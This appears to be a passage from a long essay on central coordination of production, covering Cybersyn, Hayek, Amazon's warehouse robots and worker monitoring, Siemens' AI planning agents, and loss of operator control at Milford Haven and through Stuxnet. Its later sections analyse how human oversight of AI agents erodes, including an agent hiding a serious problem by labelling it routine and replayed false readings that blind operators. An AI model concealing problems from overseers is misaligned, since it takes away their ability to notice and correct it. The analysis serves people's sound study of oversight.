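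Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines. Staff there handled about 2,000 messages a day from the length of the country, learning which roads were open, where trucks were and which places were short of fuel or raw materials. They sent available trucks where they were most needed. Gustavo Silva, who was responsible for energy at CORFO, told Medina in 2003 that the network had coordinated 200 trucks loyal to the government against 40,000 striking drivers. Americas Quarterly also gives a figure of 200 trucks, but against 50,000 trucks blockading Santiago.

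These figures come largely from participants' memories, and they cannot mean that 200 trucks did the work of 40,000, since each would have had to carry 200 trucks' worth of freight. Careful routing might have doubled or tripled what a truck delivered, so much of the freight either didn't move or moved by other means. The network made it possible to choose which few loads to move first.

On that narrower task, the government outcoordinated the strikers. It gathered reports from thousands of kilometres of road and acted on them faster than its opponents could respond. People made all the decisions, and the machines only carried messages. The strikers had an easier task, because staying at home takes much less coordination than supplying a country. They also won a concession, as the strike ended after Allende had brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi concludes that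 the network gave the government time and a stronger bargaining position. He adds that the coordination seems to have made no use of Cyberstride or the operations room, and that telegrams would have worked as well.

The network's contribution is hard to measure. Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, estimates that the strike cut industrial output by roughly 9 percent. Yet October hardly stands out in the manufacturers' association's monthly index, reprinted in the collection *Chile*. Output was 7.7 percent below the previous year's level in September, 7.0 percent below in October and 8.1 percent below in November. The index counts goods made, though, so it would not show food running out in shops while factories kept working.

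Edwards used a supply-chain model to predict how much the lack of trucks should have hurt each of twenty sectors. The four sectors the government had prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. When he assigned the priority label at random, about one assignment in ten gave a gap between priority and other sectors at least as large as the real one, so the evidence for an effect is suggestive at best. The benefit was concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution. Food and beverages, which needed coordination most, got no measurable protection. His comparison also tests the effect of priority status, which could have come from the army's help as much as from the telex machines.

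When truck owners struck again in August 1973, the government used the network in the same way. It could still find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop people from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. Twenty people had died by the middle of the month. The coup followed a few weeks later, and better coordination did nothing to stop it.

### What a centre cannot know

Cybersyn had one slow computer and less than two years. A better-equipped version might have done more, but the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no centre could plan an economy well, however good its calculations.

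The first is computation. Hayek wrote that if one mind knew every resource, every technique and everyone's preferences, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". The solution is to make the rate at which one material can replace another the same in all their uses. Suppose plant A can replace a tonne of copper with two tonnes of steel without losing output, while plant B would need four tonnes of steel to replace a tonne of copper. A planner can then move one tonne of copper from A to B and three tonnes of steel from B to A, leaving each plant with one more tonne of steel than it needs to maintain its output. The planner repeats such swaps until the rates are equal and no further swap helps. For a whole economy this is an enormous calculation, but faster computers make it easier.

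The second problem is that no central planner has the two and the four to begin with. Perhaps only a foreman at plant A knows that steel can replace copper, because he once ran out of copper. Hayek's own examples include knowing of a partly idle machine, a skill that someone could use better or surplus stock that could fill a gap in supply. He thought that such knowledge could not reach a centre as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. For example, a total of 500 tonnes of steel leaves out the foreman's knowledge that 40 of them are rusty.

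Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" must decide. He learns what he needs to know about everyone else from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and buyers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know why.

Cybersyn fits this account in some ways. Five variables per plant could not include what the foreman knew, and the engineers often didn't ask him. Cybersyn's network did least for food, where the need for coordination was greatest. But the strike counts against Hayek's argument, because a centre made good use of local knowledge. The messages were in words, so a report that a certain road was blocked did not have to fit a statistical category. Everyone at the centre shared a simple aim. Prices would have been of limited help, since the strikers were not holding out for a better freight rate.

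Defenders of planning reply that computers have since removed the obstacle, and New Statesman presents Cybersyn as a forerunner of "big data". How good this reply is depends on the kind of knowledge:

- Sensors can record stocks, idle machines and energy use without anyone filling in a form. An AI agent like the one Siemens installed in Erlangen can read such data directly, so Hayek's objection has lost most of its force here.
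- Maintenance notes, complaints and messages contain details that no statistician could have added up. Language models can read them, which makes much of this knowledge available to a centre for the first time.
- Some knowledge exists only as skill, as when a machinist hears that a bearing is about to fail. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. A learning system can acquire some of it from recordings, if someone has installed a microphone and enough bearings have failed. But the tape of Rudy Hertz's movements in Vonnegut's novel doesn't include what he would have done with a warped casting.
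- People also keep things to themselves. Shalizi notes that managers could have falsified Cybersyn's figures to hide problems or obtain easier targets. More computing power does not give them a reason to be honest.

The first two points mostly concern computation and collecting data that people or instruments have already recorded. The third concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. Hayek's argument still partly holds there, though it weakens as companies record more of what their workers do. The fourth is about incentives and would remain even if the technical problems were solved.

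Cheap computing doesn't necessarily favour central control either. Cyberstride would now run on a phone, as Shalizi points out, so each factory manager could have a copy and less reason to send the figures anywhere. A central system would have to add something that local ones could not, perhaps a model of how a shortage in one plant affects the others. Supporters of Cybersyn make a related point when, as in Red Pepper, they distinguish coordinating a whole economy from centralising it.

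AI systems could blur the choice Hayek posed between a distant board and a person on the spot. A single controller could run a copy in each plant, and each copy could act at once on what its cameras showed and its workers reported. The copies would need to pass on only what mattered elsewhere, much as prices do, but they could also explain the reason and agree on a joint response. Hayek's argument is much weaker against such a controller than against Cybersyn, which had one computer in Santiago and received five numbers a day from each plant.

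## Amazon's warehouses: software that routes robots and paces workers

An Amazon warehouse gathers far more data than Cybersyn did. It records the position, heading, destination and load of every mobile robot, and logs each time a worker scans an item. The warehouse only stores and ships goods, but its software directs robots and people in the same building, as a single controller of factories would.

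Amazon announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, up from 350,000 robots in 2021, according to Thubron's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*. It had about 1.58 million employees at the end of 2025, including people who work outside warehouses. In July 2026 the company told investors that it expected to more than double its number of robotic arms that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Climbs As Amazon Reportedly Plans Automation Initiative*. In October 2026 Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* still put the fleet at "more than a million" and reported that Amazon was building new robot factories in Texas and Indiana.

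### What DeepFleet predicts

In the same announcement, Amazon introduced an AI model named DeepFleet, which it said would coordinate the robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10 percent. It compared the model to a traffic management system for a congested city. The technical paper *DeepFleet* (2025), which Amazon Robotics published that August, describes something narrower, four neural networks that predict how robots will move.

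The networks learn from the records of hundreds of thousands of working robots. On a storage floor, a robot slides under a shelving unit, lifts it and carries it to a workstation, where a person takes items out or puts them in. On a sortation floor, it carries single packages to the right chute. The paper represents both kinds of floor as fixed locations joined by permitted moves. At any moment a robot has a location, a heading, a goal and a load (or none), and it can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait. A network has to predict what the robots will do next from recent activity on the floor.

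The four designs differ mainly in how much of the floor they take in and how they represent it:

| Design | What the network takes in | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Error in position | Error in congestion delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | One robot's last five states and actions, with the 30 robots, 100 objects and 100 floor markers nearest to it | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
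| Robot-floor | Each robot's last ten states and actions, with a snapshot of the whole floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | A minute of the whole floor as a series of images, with one pixel per location | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | Four seconds of the whole floor as a network of locations, with information passing along the links | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

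Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts during training. Amazon Robotics tested the networks on seven days of records from seven floors that it had left out of the training data. Each network predicted the next 60 seconds of traffic, basing later predictions on its earlier ones, so errors could build up. The error in position is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after aligning them in time as closely as possible. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If the real share were 20 percent, an error of 3.4 percent would mean a forecast between about 19.3 and 20.7 percent, and an error of 187 percent could mean a forecast of 57 percent.

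The robot-centric network did best on three of the four measures. Its position error was about a fifth lower than that of the graph-floor network and about half that of the robot-floor network. The robot-floor network did best only on the timing of loading and unloading, where its error was less than half as large.

The image-floor network did worse than the graph-floor one on every measure despite having about 70 times as many parameters and more training data, so its design is the most likely cause. Robots interact from one pixel to the next, and the paper suggests that this kind of network handles such fine detail badly. The cause of the robot-centric network's lead over the robot-floor one is less certain, because the robot-centric network had seven times as much training data. Larger versions of the robot-centric and graph-floor networks did make better use of additional data, and for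 the graph-floor design the pattern was regular enough to extrapolate to about a billion parameters. However, these scaling results measure error during training, not accuracy on unfamiliar floors.

All these tests measured how well the networks predicted robot traffic. No network chose a route or prevented a jam, and the paper presents forecasting congestion, rerouting robots and rescheduling their work as later applications. Yet Amazon had announced some weeks earlier that DeepFleet "coordinates our robots' movements". Amazon may have built a routing tool that the paper does not cover on top of the networks. But it gave no method or baseline for the 10 percent figure, which Infobae reported in 2026, on the company's word, as a saving already made. BTW Media points out that independent comparisons are scarce because Amazon is both the developer and the main customer.

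### How central the control is

The network that forecast warehouse traffic best used only each robot's surroundings, not a view of the whole warehouse. Jams spread from one robot to its neighbours, so local predictions can add up to a good forecast for the whole floor. Amazon Robotics runs a copy of the network for every robot. To settle conflicts, each robot reserves the locations it needs and waits if another robot has already reserved one of them.

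This doesn't show that the warehouse could run without a central coordinator, because one chose the goal included in each robot's record. The arrangement is like a taxi company whose drivers watch only the cars around them while a dispatcher picks every destination. Whoever controls the dispatcher controls what the company does, even if the drivers steer freely. The networks also learned by imitating robots that other software already directed. Their success shows how much information is enough to reproduce that traffic for a minute, but a planner with a view of the whole floor might still find better routes than any in the records.

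A robot in Japan cannot block one in Louisiana, so there is no traffic to coordinate between buildings. The sites could use the same trained network without sharing information from moment to moment. They would not then form a single controller, but a flaw in the network would appear at every site that used it. Such a system would have a centre that assigns tasks, copies of the network that move the robots, and a company that decides what the system is for, so "one mind" would describe it poorly.

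In June 2026 Amazon announced a new version of Proteus, a robot that moves heavy carts, that workers can direct in ordinary language. Earlier versions needed custom software, according to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*. Scott Dresser, the head of Amazon Robotics, said that the worker tells the robot what to do and it works out "the priority, the route, the timing". FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that Amazon is still testing the robot in its labs and expects to use it in Europe in the first half of 2027. People on the floor would be able to command the robot directly, while the robot would take over part of the scheduling. A site that adopts it will need a rule for when two workers, or a worker and the central coordinator, give the same robot conflicting instructions.

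### How software paces people

According to Amazon, a system named Sequoia coordinates thousands of mobile robots and a set of robotic arms at its site in Shreveport, Louisiana, to bring items to workers at fixed stations. Workers therefore walk much less. Mohammed Khan, now a senior manager at a warehouse in Tracy, California, used to walk about ten miles a day when he collected orders by hand, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'*. But walking also put time between items, and at a station the next item can arrive as soon as the worker finishes the last.

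Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pace, measure or discipline human work. CNIL, the French data protection authority, described Amazon's version after investigating its warehouses in France. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each worker carries a scanner that records tasks such as storing, picking and packing in real time.

When an Amazon warehouse worker puts books on a shelving unit, she scans each one as she stores it. If she scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last, the system flags a possible error, because people who work that fast tend to make mistakes. Amazon named this alert the "Stow Machine Gun". If her scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more, the system records "idle time". Another indicator covers gaps of one to ten minutes, though PPC Land reports that a French court found it applies only just before and after scheduled breaks.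 According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, her supervisor can look up her latest error, the time of each scan, how many items she scanned in the last hour and when she paused. The supervisor may then offer her coaching or move her to a task with a backlog. Amazon kept the data for 31 days and also used them to plan work and assess each employee weekly.

OnLabor describes a timer in Amazon's US warehouses that starts when a worker picks or stores an item and counts the seconds until the next one. Shifts there last ten to twelve hours, with one 30-minute break and two 15-minute breaks.

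None of this needs advanced AI. Chile's Cyberstride software flagged abnormal values in much the same way, but for whole mills. Amazon's indicators follow individual workers, and supervisors can see them at once.

SecurityWeek reports that Amazon said it measured idle time to find and fix supply chain problems quickly, not to control workers' every movement. The regulator objected that workers might have to justify any pause, however short. Both can be right, because the scanner records the same gap whether a conveyor jams or a worker needs a rest, and somebody has to ask which it was. Amazon nevertheless promised to switch off the alert for fast scanning and to raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. The promise shows that managers control the pace, since they could change the threshold whenever they chose and workers could not. The French court later accepted all three indicators,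 but not the 31 days of storage.

### Injuries and the pace of work

The most informative study of robots and injuries at Amazon, by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, appeared in *ILR Review* in April 2025. They compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from more than 150 sites between 2016 and 2019. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* reports that they found 40 percent fewer severe injuries at robotic sites and 77 percent more non-severe ones, such as strains. On these figures, robots would raise the total number of injuries unless severe injuries had previously outnumbered non-severe ones by nearly two to one. A non-severe injury can still require a worker to move to restricted duties.

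The study found evidence that faster work contributed to the additional strains. In online comments, warehouse workers described lighter physical work but higher targets, sometimes two or three times those at conventional sites. These comments are weak evidence, since people with a grievance may be more likely to post, but they fit the pattern in the injury records. If pace is the cause, the harm comes more from the target than from the robot, and Amazon could install robots without raising the targets as much. The study compares sites, so it cannot prove that any particular robot injured anyone. It also predates the robotic arms that Amazon is now adding.

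The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions, found higher injury rates at robotic warehouses than at others in data from 2017 to 2020. OnLabor mentions one site where the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. This seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries in the *ILR Review* study, but the coalition may count some injuries as serious that Burtch and his colleagues put in the milder group. iProUP's *Amazon amplía su flota de robots y crecen las dudas* reports Amazon's objection that the coalition relies on old data. The *ILR Review* study also relies on old data.

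Other figures cover all of Amazon's warehouses, with or without robots. In December 2024 a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported on an 18-month investigation. According to Infobae, it found that Amazon's warehouses had 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that over seven years their workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in other warehouses. These two figures are closer than they look, because Amazon is large enough to raise the industry average. The union coalition's figures for 2024, quoted by Engadget, give Amazon 39 percent of US warehouse workers and 56 percent of serious injuries. By these figures, Amazon's serious injury rate was about twice that of other warehouses, but only about 44 percent above the industry average.

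Amazon replies that between 2019 and 2025 its worldwide rate of recordable incidents fell by 43 percent and its rate of incidents that cause people to miss work fell by 70 percent. This doesn't contradict the critics, since a company can nearly halve its injury rate and still have a higher one than its competitors. The larger fall in lost-time incidents could reflect a shift from severe injuries to milder ones, although that rate can also fall when an employer gives injured people lighter duties. Amazon's figures don't separate robotic sites from conventional ones, so they don't show whether robots make the work safer.

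### What workers can still decide

There is less evidence on workers' autonomy than on injuries, and most of it comes from interviews. Capital's *Amazon a depășit un milion de roboți în depozite* reports that Greenwood argues a robot working close to people can set their pace, and that workers who lose control over how they do their jobs may also lose bargaining power, individually and collectively. A warehouse worker named Hylton told the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung that his site had gone from 18 million items in 2018 to 24 million in 2024, and he worries that managers will compare his output with that of robots. His figures don't show that each person worked faster, because the site may have hired more people.

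Other workers have gained some control. Briana Brager, who started at the Tracy warehouse as a picker, now monitors the robots there and sends colleagues to deal with stoppages and stuck packages. "We call the shots," she said. Amazon says that its most automated sites need 30 percent more people in maintenance, reliability and engineering. The figure does not show how many workers move up into such jobs and how many stay at the stations.

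In Chin and colleagues' terms, Amazon's management has kept control of its warehouses, while the people at the stations have lost much of theirs. These workers are also at a disadvantage if they want to slow the line together, because scanners track each of them separately and a supervisor can bring in people from elsewhere during the shift. Amazon could outcoordinate its workers this way with fairly simple software, even if no machine had aims of its own.

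Workers can still put strong pressure on Amazon because its warehouses cannot yet run without them. According to Thubron, Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the items at the site where Amazon had installed it by mid-2025. The Tracy warehouse has grown from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 3,000, which Amazon attributes mainly to demand. Even some forecasts of very rapid industrial growth include a stage in which AI directs human labour. But internal documents that *The New York Times* cited in 2025 projected that Amazon might need 160,000 fewer people than planned by 2027 and 600,000 fewer by 2033. Another internal document, which Business Insider reported in August 2026, describes fully automated delivery stations, with a pilot in 2028. Amazon says that the hiring figures were projections, not decisions, and that the delivery stations are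 an early-stage concept whose reported costs and dates are wrong. If it did build them, a strike by the people who sort its packages would have much less effect.

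## The Siemens plant in Erlangen: an AI agent as factory manager

Amazon's software sends robots and people to their next task. At its factory in Erlangen, in southern Germany, Siemens is testing AI on the higher-level decision of what to make next and on which lines. The factory makes power electronics and automation equipment. According to NVIDIA (2026), it produces more than a thousand products a year, so its lines often have to switch from one product to another.

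In January 2026 Siemens announced that it and NVIDIA aimed to build "the world's first fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", starting that year with Erlangen. An "AI Brain" would continuously analyse a digital twin of the factory (a computer model fed with data from the real one), test improvements on it and apply the successful ones on the shop floor. In October the companies presented two applications, one that prepares the inspection of circuit boards and one that plans production. A joint team had built them in under ten months and tested them during normal production. The companies plan to add more in the coming months, according to Habertürk's *Siemens ve NVIDIA'dan otonom üretim ortaklığı*.

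### Inspection trained on simulated boards

Cameras check the circuit boards in Erlangen's drives and frequency converters for faults. The boards change often, depending on the configuration. According to cash.ch, someone used to have to teach the inspection system by hand what a good version of each changed board looked like, which took several hours and stopped production. TecnoAndroid's *Siemens e NVIDIA, l’AI entra nelle fabbriche* reports that engineers preparing a new board also had to wait for physical prototypes, which could take several weeks.

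The new application uses generated images instead. Siemens has precise data on a board's design and on how the line will make it. NVIDIA's simulation technology uses these data to produce photorealistic images of good and faulty boards. Engineers train the inspection system on the images before the first real board exists. Siemens says this cuts engineering work by up to 85 percent and time to market by up to 40 percent.

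The method works only if the simulated faults resemble real ones. A system trained on images of crooked components may miss a hairline crack that nobody thought to simulate. NVIDIA reports that a related system, which Spingence is developing for the hardware maker Cooler Master, catches 99.6 percent of defects and has cut the number missed by 78 percent. By those figures, the earlier inspection missed about 18 defects in a thousand and the new one misses 4. For Erlangen, the companies have publicised the time saved, which is worth much less if the cameras miss more faults.

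### Planning with an agent

The planning agent handles problems like the pump maker's urgent order for steel housings. Planners in Erlangen used to weigh capacity, materials, delivery dates and the load on each line from experience. Now, when an order arrives, an AI agent generates several production scenarios and shows the planner how each would affect performance indicators. NVIDIA says that for rush orders the agents run simulations in a Siemens program that balances costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so the planner doesn't have to query each system separately. The companies test a proposal on a digital twin of the whole plant before anyone carries it out. According to cash.ch, a person then works out with the agents how to implement the plan.

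Suppose a customer wants 300 frequency converters within a week. The agent might propose interrupting the line that already makes them, which would delay another customer's order by two days, or resetting an idle line, which would take half a shift. It might also propose waiting for a free slot, which would disrupt nothing but deliver three days late. The planner can reject all three, but if they look sensible she may never think of a fourth, so the agent shapes the decision even without authority to make it. Whoever chose the indicators set the agent's aim, so if late deliveries count for little, waiting will always look best.

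The digital twin can catch plans that will not work, such as one that needs a component the plant has run out of. But if the twin allows 30 minutes for a changeover that really takes 50, plans with many such changeovers will look cheaper than they are, and an agent searching for the cheapest plan will tend to pick them. Testing the chosen plan on the same twin will not reveal the error. A planner who has stood beside the line during a changeover might notice it, as Hayek's "man on the spot" would. Siemens could also find it by comparing each plan's forecast with what happened.

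It should be easy to stop this agent today. It proposes plans, while conventional controllers run the machines, so the planners could go back to drawing up schedules themselves, as they did until recently. That becomes harder once the people who remember how to do this have left.

### A defect on NVIDIA's model production line

The planning agents in Erlangen build on NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, or FOX. It is a reference design that developers adapt by connecting their own plant's data and tools. NVIDIA describes the result as an "autonomous" and "centralized" factory manager agent. A language model interprets each task and passes parts of it to specialised agents. NVIDIA illustrates this with a line that solders components onto the surface of circuit boards:

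1. The line's optical inspection system raises an alert about a board.
2. The factory manager agent calls a visual inspection agent, which examines the board again using one of NVIDIA's Cosmos models.
3. A fleet management agent sends a robot to take the board to the rework station.
4. A root-cause agent searches the machines' readings over time for anomalies that could explain the defect. It might find, say, that an oven has been getting hotter.
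5. The system writes a report with the evidence and a recommended correction.

The example ends with a recommendation, so somebody still has to act on it. NVIDIA demonstrated the fleet agent with Isaac Sim, its robot simulator, so the example is weak evidence of how such agents would cope with a blocked aisle or a robot that drops the board.

The plant's owner, through its developers, defines which decisions an operator must review. On this line, the owner could let the repeat inspection and the transport go ahead unattended, because a mistake would cause little more than a wasted trip. It could leave decisions to scrap a batch, change an oven's temperature or stop the line to an operator. Retraining the inspection system should probably be an operator's decision too. NVIDIA says factory manager agents can find gaps in a model's accuracy, collect or generate new training data, retrain the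 model and put it back into production. If an unsupervised agent made a mistake in doing this, the plant would lose its means of noticing later defects.

FOX also enforces access policies, which limit what an agent can reach. An agent without a connection to the oven cannot change its temperature, even if a tired operator approves a bad proposal. Access policies are therefore better protection than operator approval against actions that an agent should never take.

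The whole system can run on a computer beside the factory manager's desk, which keeps production records and images inside the plant. Two factories using FOX this way need not share any information, so, like Amazon's separate warehouses, they would not form a single controller. But running it locally also puts the agent inside the plant's network with links to machines and robot fleets, the kind of standing access that CISA and its partner agencies prefer to avoid.

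According to NVIDIA, four Taiwanese manufacturers are the first to deploy agents based on FOX. Most of the benefits NVIDIA lists are projections. Foxconn is building a system that connects hundreds of specialised agents and gives managers answers and action plans. It expects to find the causes of faults much faster. Pegatron estimates that better use of its robots will remove the need for expensive standby machines and cut the cost of redundant equipment by 15 percent. Without them, the plant could become more dependent on its agent, since standby machines are also useful when coordination fails. Advantech already has an agent that autonomously manages the air conditioning and lighting in its factories.

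### Factories that run in the dark

Factories with nobody on the production floor are much older than these agents. Since 2001, the Japanese robot maker FANUC has run a plant near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other FANUC robots day and night without light or heating. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), AI researcher Toby Walsh describes the plant as operating without human supervision, but he doesn't mention who repairs the robots or decides how many to build. His account also doesn't imply that one system makes the decisions. Robots that repeat the same assembly steps can work from fixed programs, and people elsewhere in the company can set the output.

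The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi also promotes its smartphone plant in Beijing as a dark factory, but a company's publicity is poor evidence of who maintains its machines or how its software divides up decisions. 人民網日本語版's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), an article from the Japanese edition of the Chinese state newspaper *People's Daily*, describes two other Chinese plants in more detail. At ten in the evening, driverless vehicles at Shenyang Machine Tool were carrying parts to more than ten large machining centres, with hardly anyone in sight. The company says productivity has risen by 50 percent. Its AI raises an alarm when it detects somebody smoking, which suggests that people still come in. At an ore-processing plant in the Ansteel group, robots inspect and clean around two huge grinding mills, while employees control the entire process from a centre two kilometres away.

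Plants of this kind work best when they make large numbers of the same thing. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, writes that a machining cell making one part for weeks can run overnight unattended, while changes in the product mix, or a single fixture slipping out of tolerance, can cause trouble. Maintenance also limits these plants, because an unattended plant has to predict its own breakdowns. Many companies have installed "digital shadows" for this purpose, but these display sensor data and cannot act on the equipment, so a person has to monitor them.

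Erlangen has many people on the floor and an AI agent that drafts plans for the whole plant, whereas a lights-out plant can run without people on the floor and still have no AI in charge of its plans. Erlangen makes many products in small numbers, and operators with AI-guided tools work alongside fully automated assembly lines, according to Machine Design's *Factory Tour*, which is based on a visit that Siemens sponsored. The agent's proposals take effect only when a person acts on them, so the human planner completes the loop that Singh finds missing in many installations.

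### Announcement and practice

By late 2026, then, Siemens had better tools for inspection and planning in Erlangen, and it was not yet running the "fully AI-driven" site that it announced in January. It is still aiming for more autonomy. Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* lists among the partnership's goals digital twins that deliver real-time optimisation "without human intervention". The figures that Siemens and its managers have published need some care:

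| Company figure | What it refers to | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 85% less engineering effort | Preparing production of new circuit boards | The average saving |
| Up to 20% cost savings | Production planning with agents | Which costs, and how much Siemens has saved so far |
| More than 100 AI algorithms in use | Production, logistics, quality control and maintenance | How many can change anything without a person |
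| 69% higher productivity | AI, digital twins and robotics at the site | Over what period |
| Automation rising from 30–40% to 70–80% | Factories in general | What the percentage is a share of |

The 20 percent figure shows how easily such claims become exaggerated when repeated. dpa-AFX (2026) calls it "potential cost savings", while TecnoAndroid lists a cut of up to 20 percent in production costs among the project's results. The new agent probably contributed little to the 69 percent productivity gain. Cedrik Neike, the Siemens board member for digital industries, says that productivity in Erlangen grows by 7 percent a year, and at that rate a 69 percent gain would take almost eight years.

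Neike also told reporters that AI could make it possible to automate 70 or 80 percent of a factory, compared with 30 or 40 percent so far. If he meant working hours, people's share of the work would fall from 60 to 70 percent to 20 to 30 percent, and the same output would need about 30 to 50 percent as many workers. But this is an executive's forecast about a product his company sells. The Erlangen electronics factory employs about 1,000 people, and Siemens plans to invest 500 million euros in expanding it by 2030.

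### When proposals outrun the people who check them

A planner can probably keep up with new orders, but alarms come much faster. In a post about AI agents for alarm management, NVIDIA says industrial machinery often raises hundreds of alarms an hour, more than technicians can sort through. The agent it proposes looks up the machine's history and the correct procedure, runs specialist checks, and drafts a probable cause and a recommended action. It has to do this in seconds because the operator is waiting.

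At 300 alarms an hour, one operator has 12 seconds for each. If she needs two minutes to check a recommendation properly, she can check 30 an hour, and the plant would need ten operators to check them all. The agent saves her the work of gathering evidence, which used to limit how many recommendations anyone could write, but she still has to judge whether the evidence supports each one. Once more than 30 arrive in an hour, she must either let a queue build up or approve some without checking. Her managers can see a growing queue but not an unchecked approval, so she has reason to approve. Approving without checking would be passive loss of control, even though the plant's records would show a human decision every time.

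Companies may then give the agent more authority because of those records. Sight Machine (2026), which sells AI agents to manufacturers, says that its agents start by making recommendations and that customers can let them control specific settings directly once they have proved reliable. Starting with advice is sensible, but if operators approve nearly everything because they have no time to check it, the company learns very little about the quality of the advice from a high approval rate. It would learn more by tracking what happened after each recommendation. It could also insert a few deliberately wrong recommendations, block them from reaching the machines, and count how many the operators catch.

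An owner can also reduce the number of decisions that need a person. If 270 of the 300 alarms call for minor actions that are easy to undo, the agent could handle those by itself and keep a log, which would leave the operator two minutes for each of the other 30. A person should decide which alarms are minor, because the agent could keep a serious problem from the operator by labelling it as routine. The owner could instead limit the agent's proposals to the number the staff can check, with some loss of output.

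Any such system also needs a rule for proposals that nobody answers. Stafford Beer made a similar choice for Cybersyn when he set how long a factory had to solve a problem before the centre stepped in. If a proposal takes effect unless an operator objects, the agent gains the most control when the operators are busiest, such as in an emergency like the one at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, when alarms overwhelmed the control room. If an unanswered proposal lapses, the operators keep their veto, but the plant may lose output and needs conventional controls that can hold the process in a safe state while it waits.

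## Milford Haven and Stuxnet: how operators lost control of automated plants

The alarms at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales came at the end of a long morning. On Sunday 24 July 1994 a severe electrical storm upset several of its units, and lightning started a fire that shut down the unit feeding the others. Staff then shut down every unit of the Pembroke Cracking Company, which ran part of the site, except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. About five hours after the trouble began, there was an explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, traces it back to a valve:

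1. A control valve at the outlet of a vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open.
2. Pumps kept sending flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full.
3. The liquid could then escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare, the burner where a refinery disposes of unwanted gas.
4. The flare system could not handle so much liquid. An outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour.
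5. The cloud reached a source of ignition about 110 metres away and exploded.

The explosion had disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn. The last one went out on Tuesday evening.

Excessive alarms were only part of the operators' difficulty at Milford Haven, although people usually cite the accident as a case of too much information. HSE says the number of alarms made the operators less effective, but it also found that the control panel's graphics gave no overview of the process. The operators needed to notice that liquid was entering a vessel and none was leaving. A display comparing flow in with flow out would have pointed to the closed outlet, even though the valve's own indicator falsely showed it open.

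The operators could still have stopped the unit, as staff had stopped the others. HSE lists the causes as including the attempts to keep it running, poor maintenance, and a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety. Long before the pipe broke, the operators had suffered what industrial security specialists call a loss of view.

### Stuxnet and the false normal reading

Stuxnet, a computer worm reported in 2010, sabotaged industrial machinery. Its best-known target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* describes an early version that interfered with the valves supplying the gas. The code recorded the plant's normal readings and replayed them during the attack, so the operators did not know anything was wrong. It also blocked changes to the valves, so they could not control the process.

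*W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that the later version of Stuxnet included the first rootkit for PLCs, the controllers that run individual machines. A rootkit is software that hides changes to a system from its users. A false value from a PLC can pass up to every screen in the company.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that a major problem struck at least 11 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, between November 2009 and late January 2010, but leaves open whether Stuxnet caused it. Up to ten percent of centrifuges of this type broke each year in normal use. In a hall of a thousand, that would be up to about two a week, so a few extra breakages would hardly have looked like sabotage.

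The operators at Natanz needed a measurement that did not pass through the infected controllers. Better alarms would not have helped, because the alarms depended on the same readings as the screens.

### Wiener: a stop is useless without knowing when to use it

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, which Stafford Beer later applied to Chile's factories.

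A machine may work so fast that it finishes its task long before anyone understands how, and by then criticism comes too late. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can brake.

Control also requires information. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but they cannot stand up because they cannot sense their own position. Similarly, Wiener wrote that when a machine works too fast for us, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A law requiring a stop button does not solve this problem by itself.

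Milford Haven fits the second reason much better than the first. The operators had hours to act, and they would have lost control of even a much slower plant if its valve indicator had been wrong.

Wiener's own industrial example also unfolds slowly. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns only after six months that he should have stopped it. If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, about 1.8 million are unsold by then. He could have stopped production on any day, but the program's aim left out sales, and he learned about sales too late. Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine in time, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

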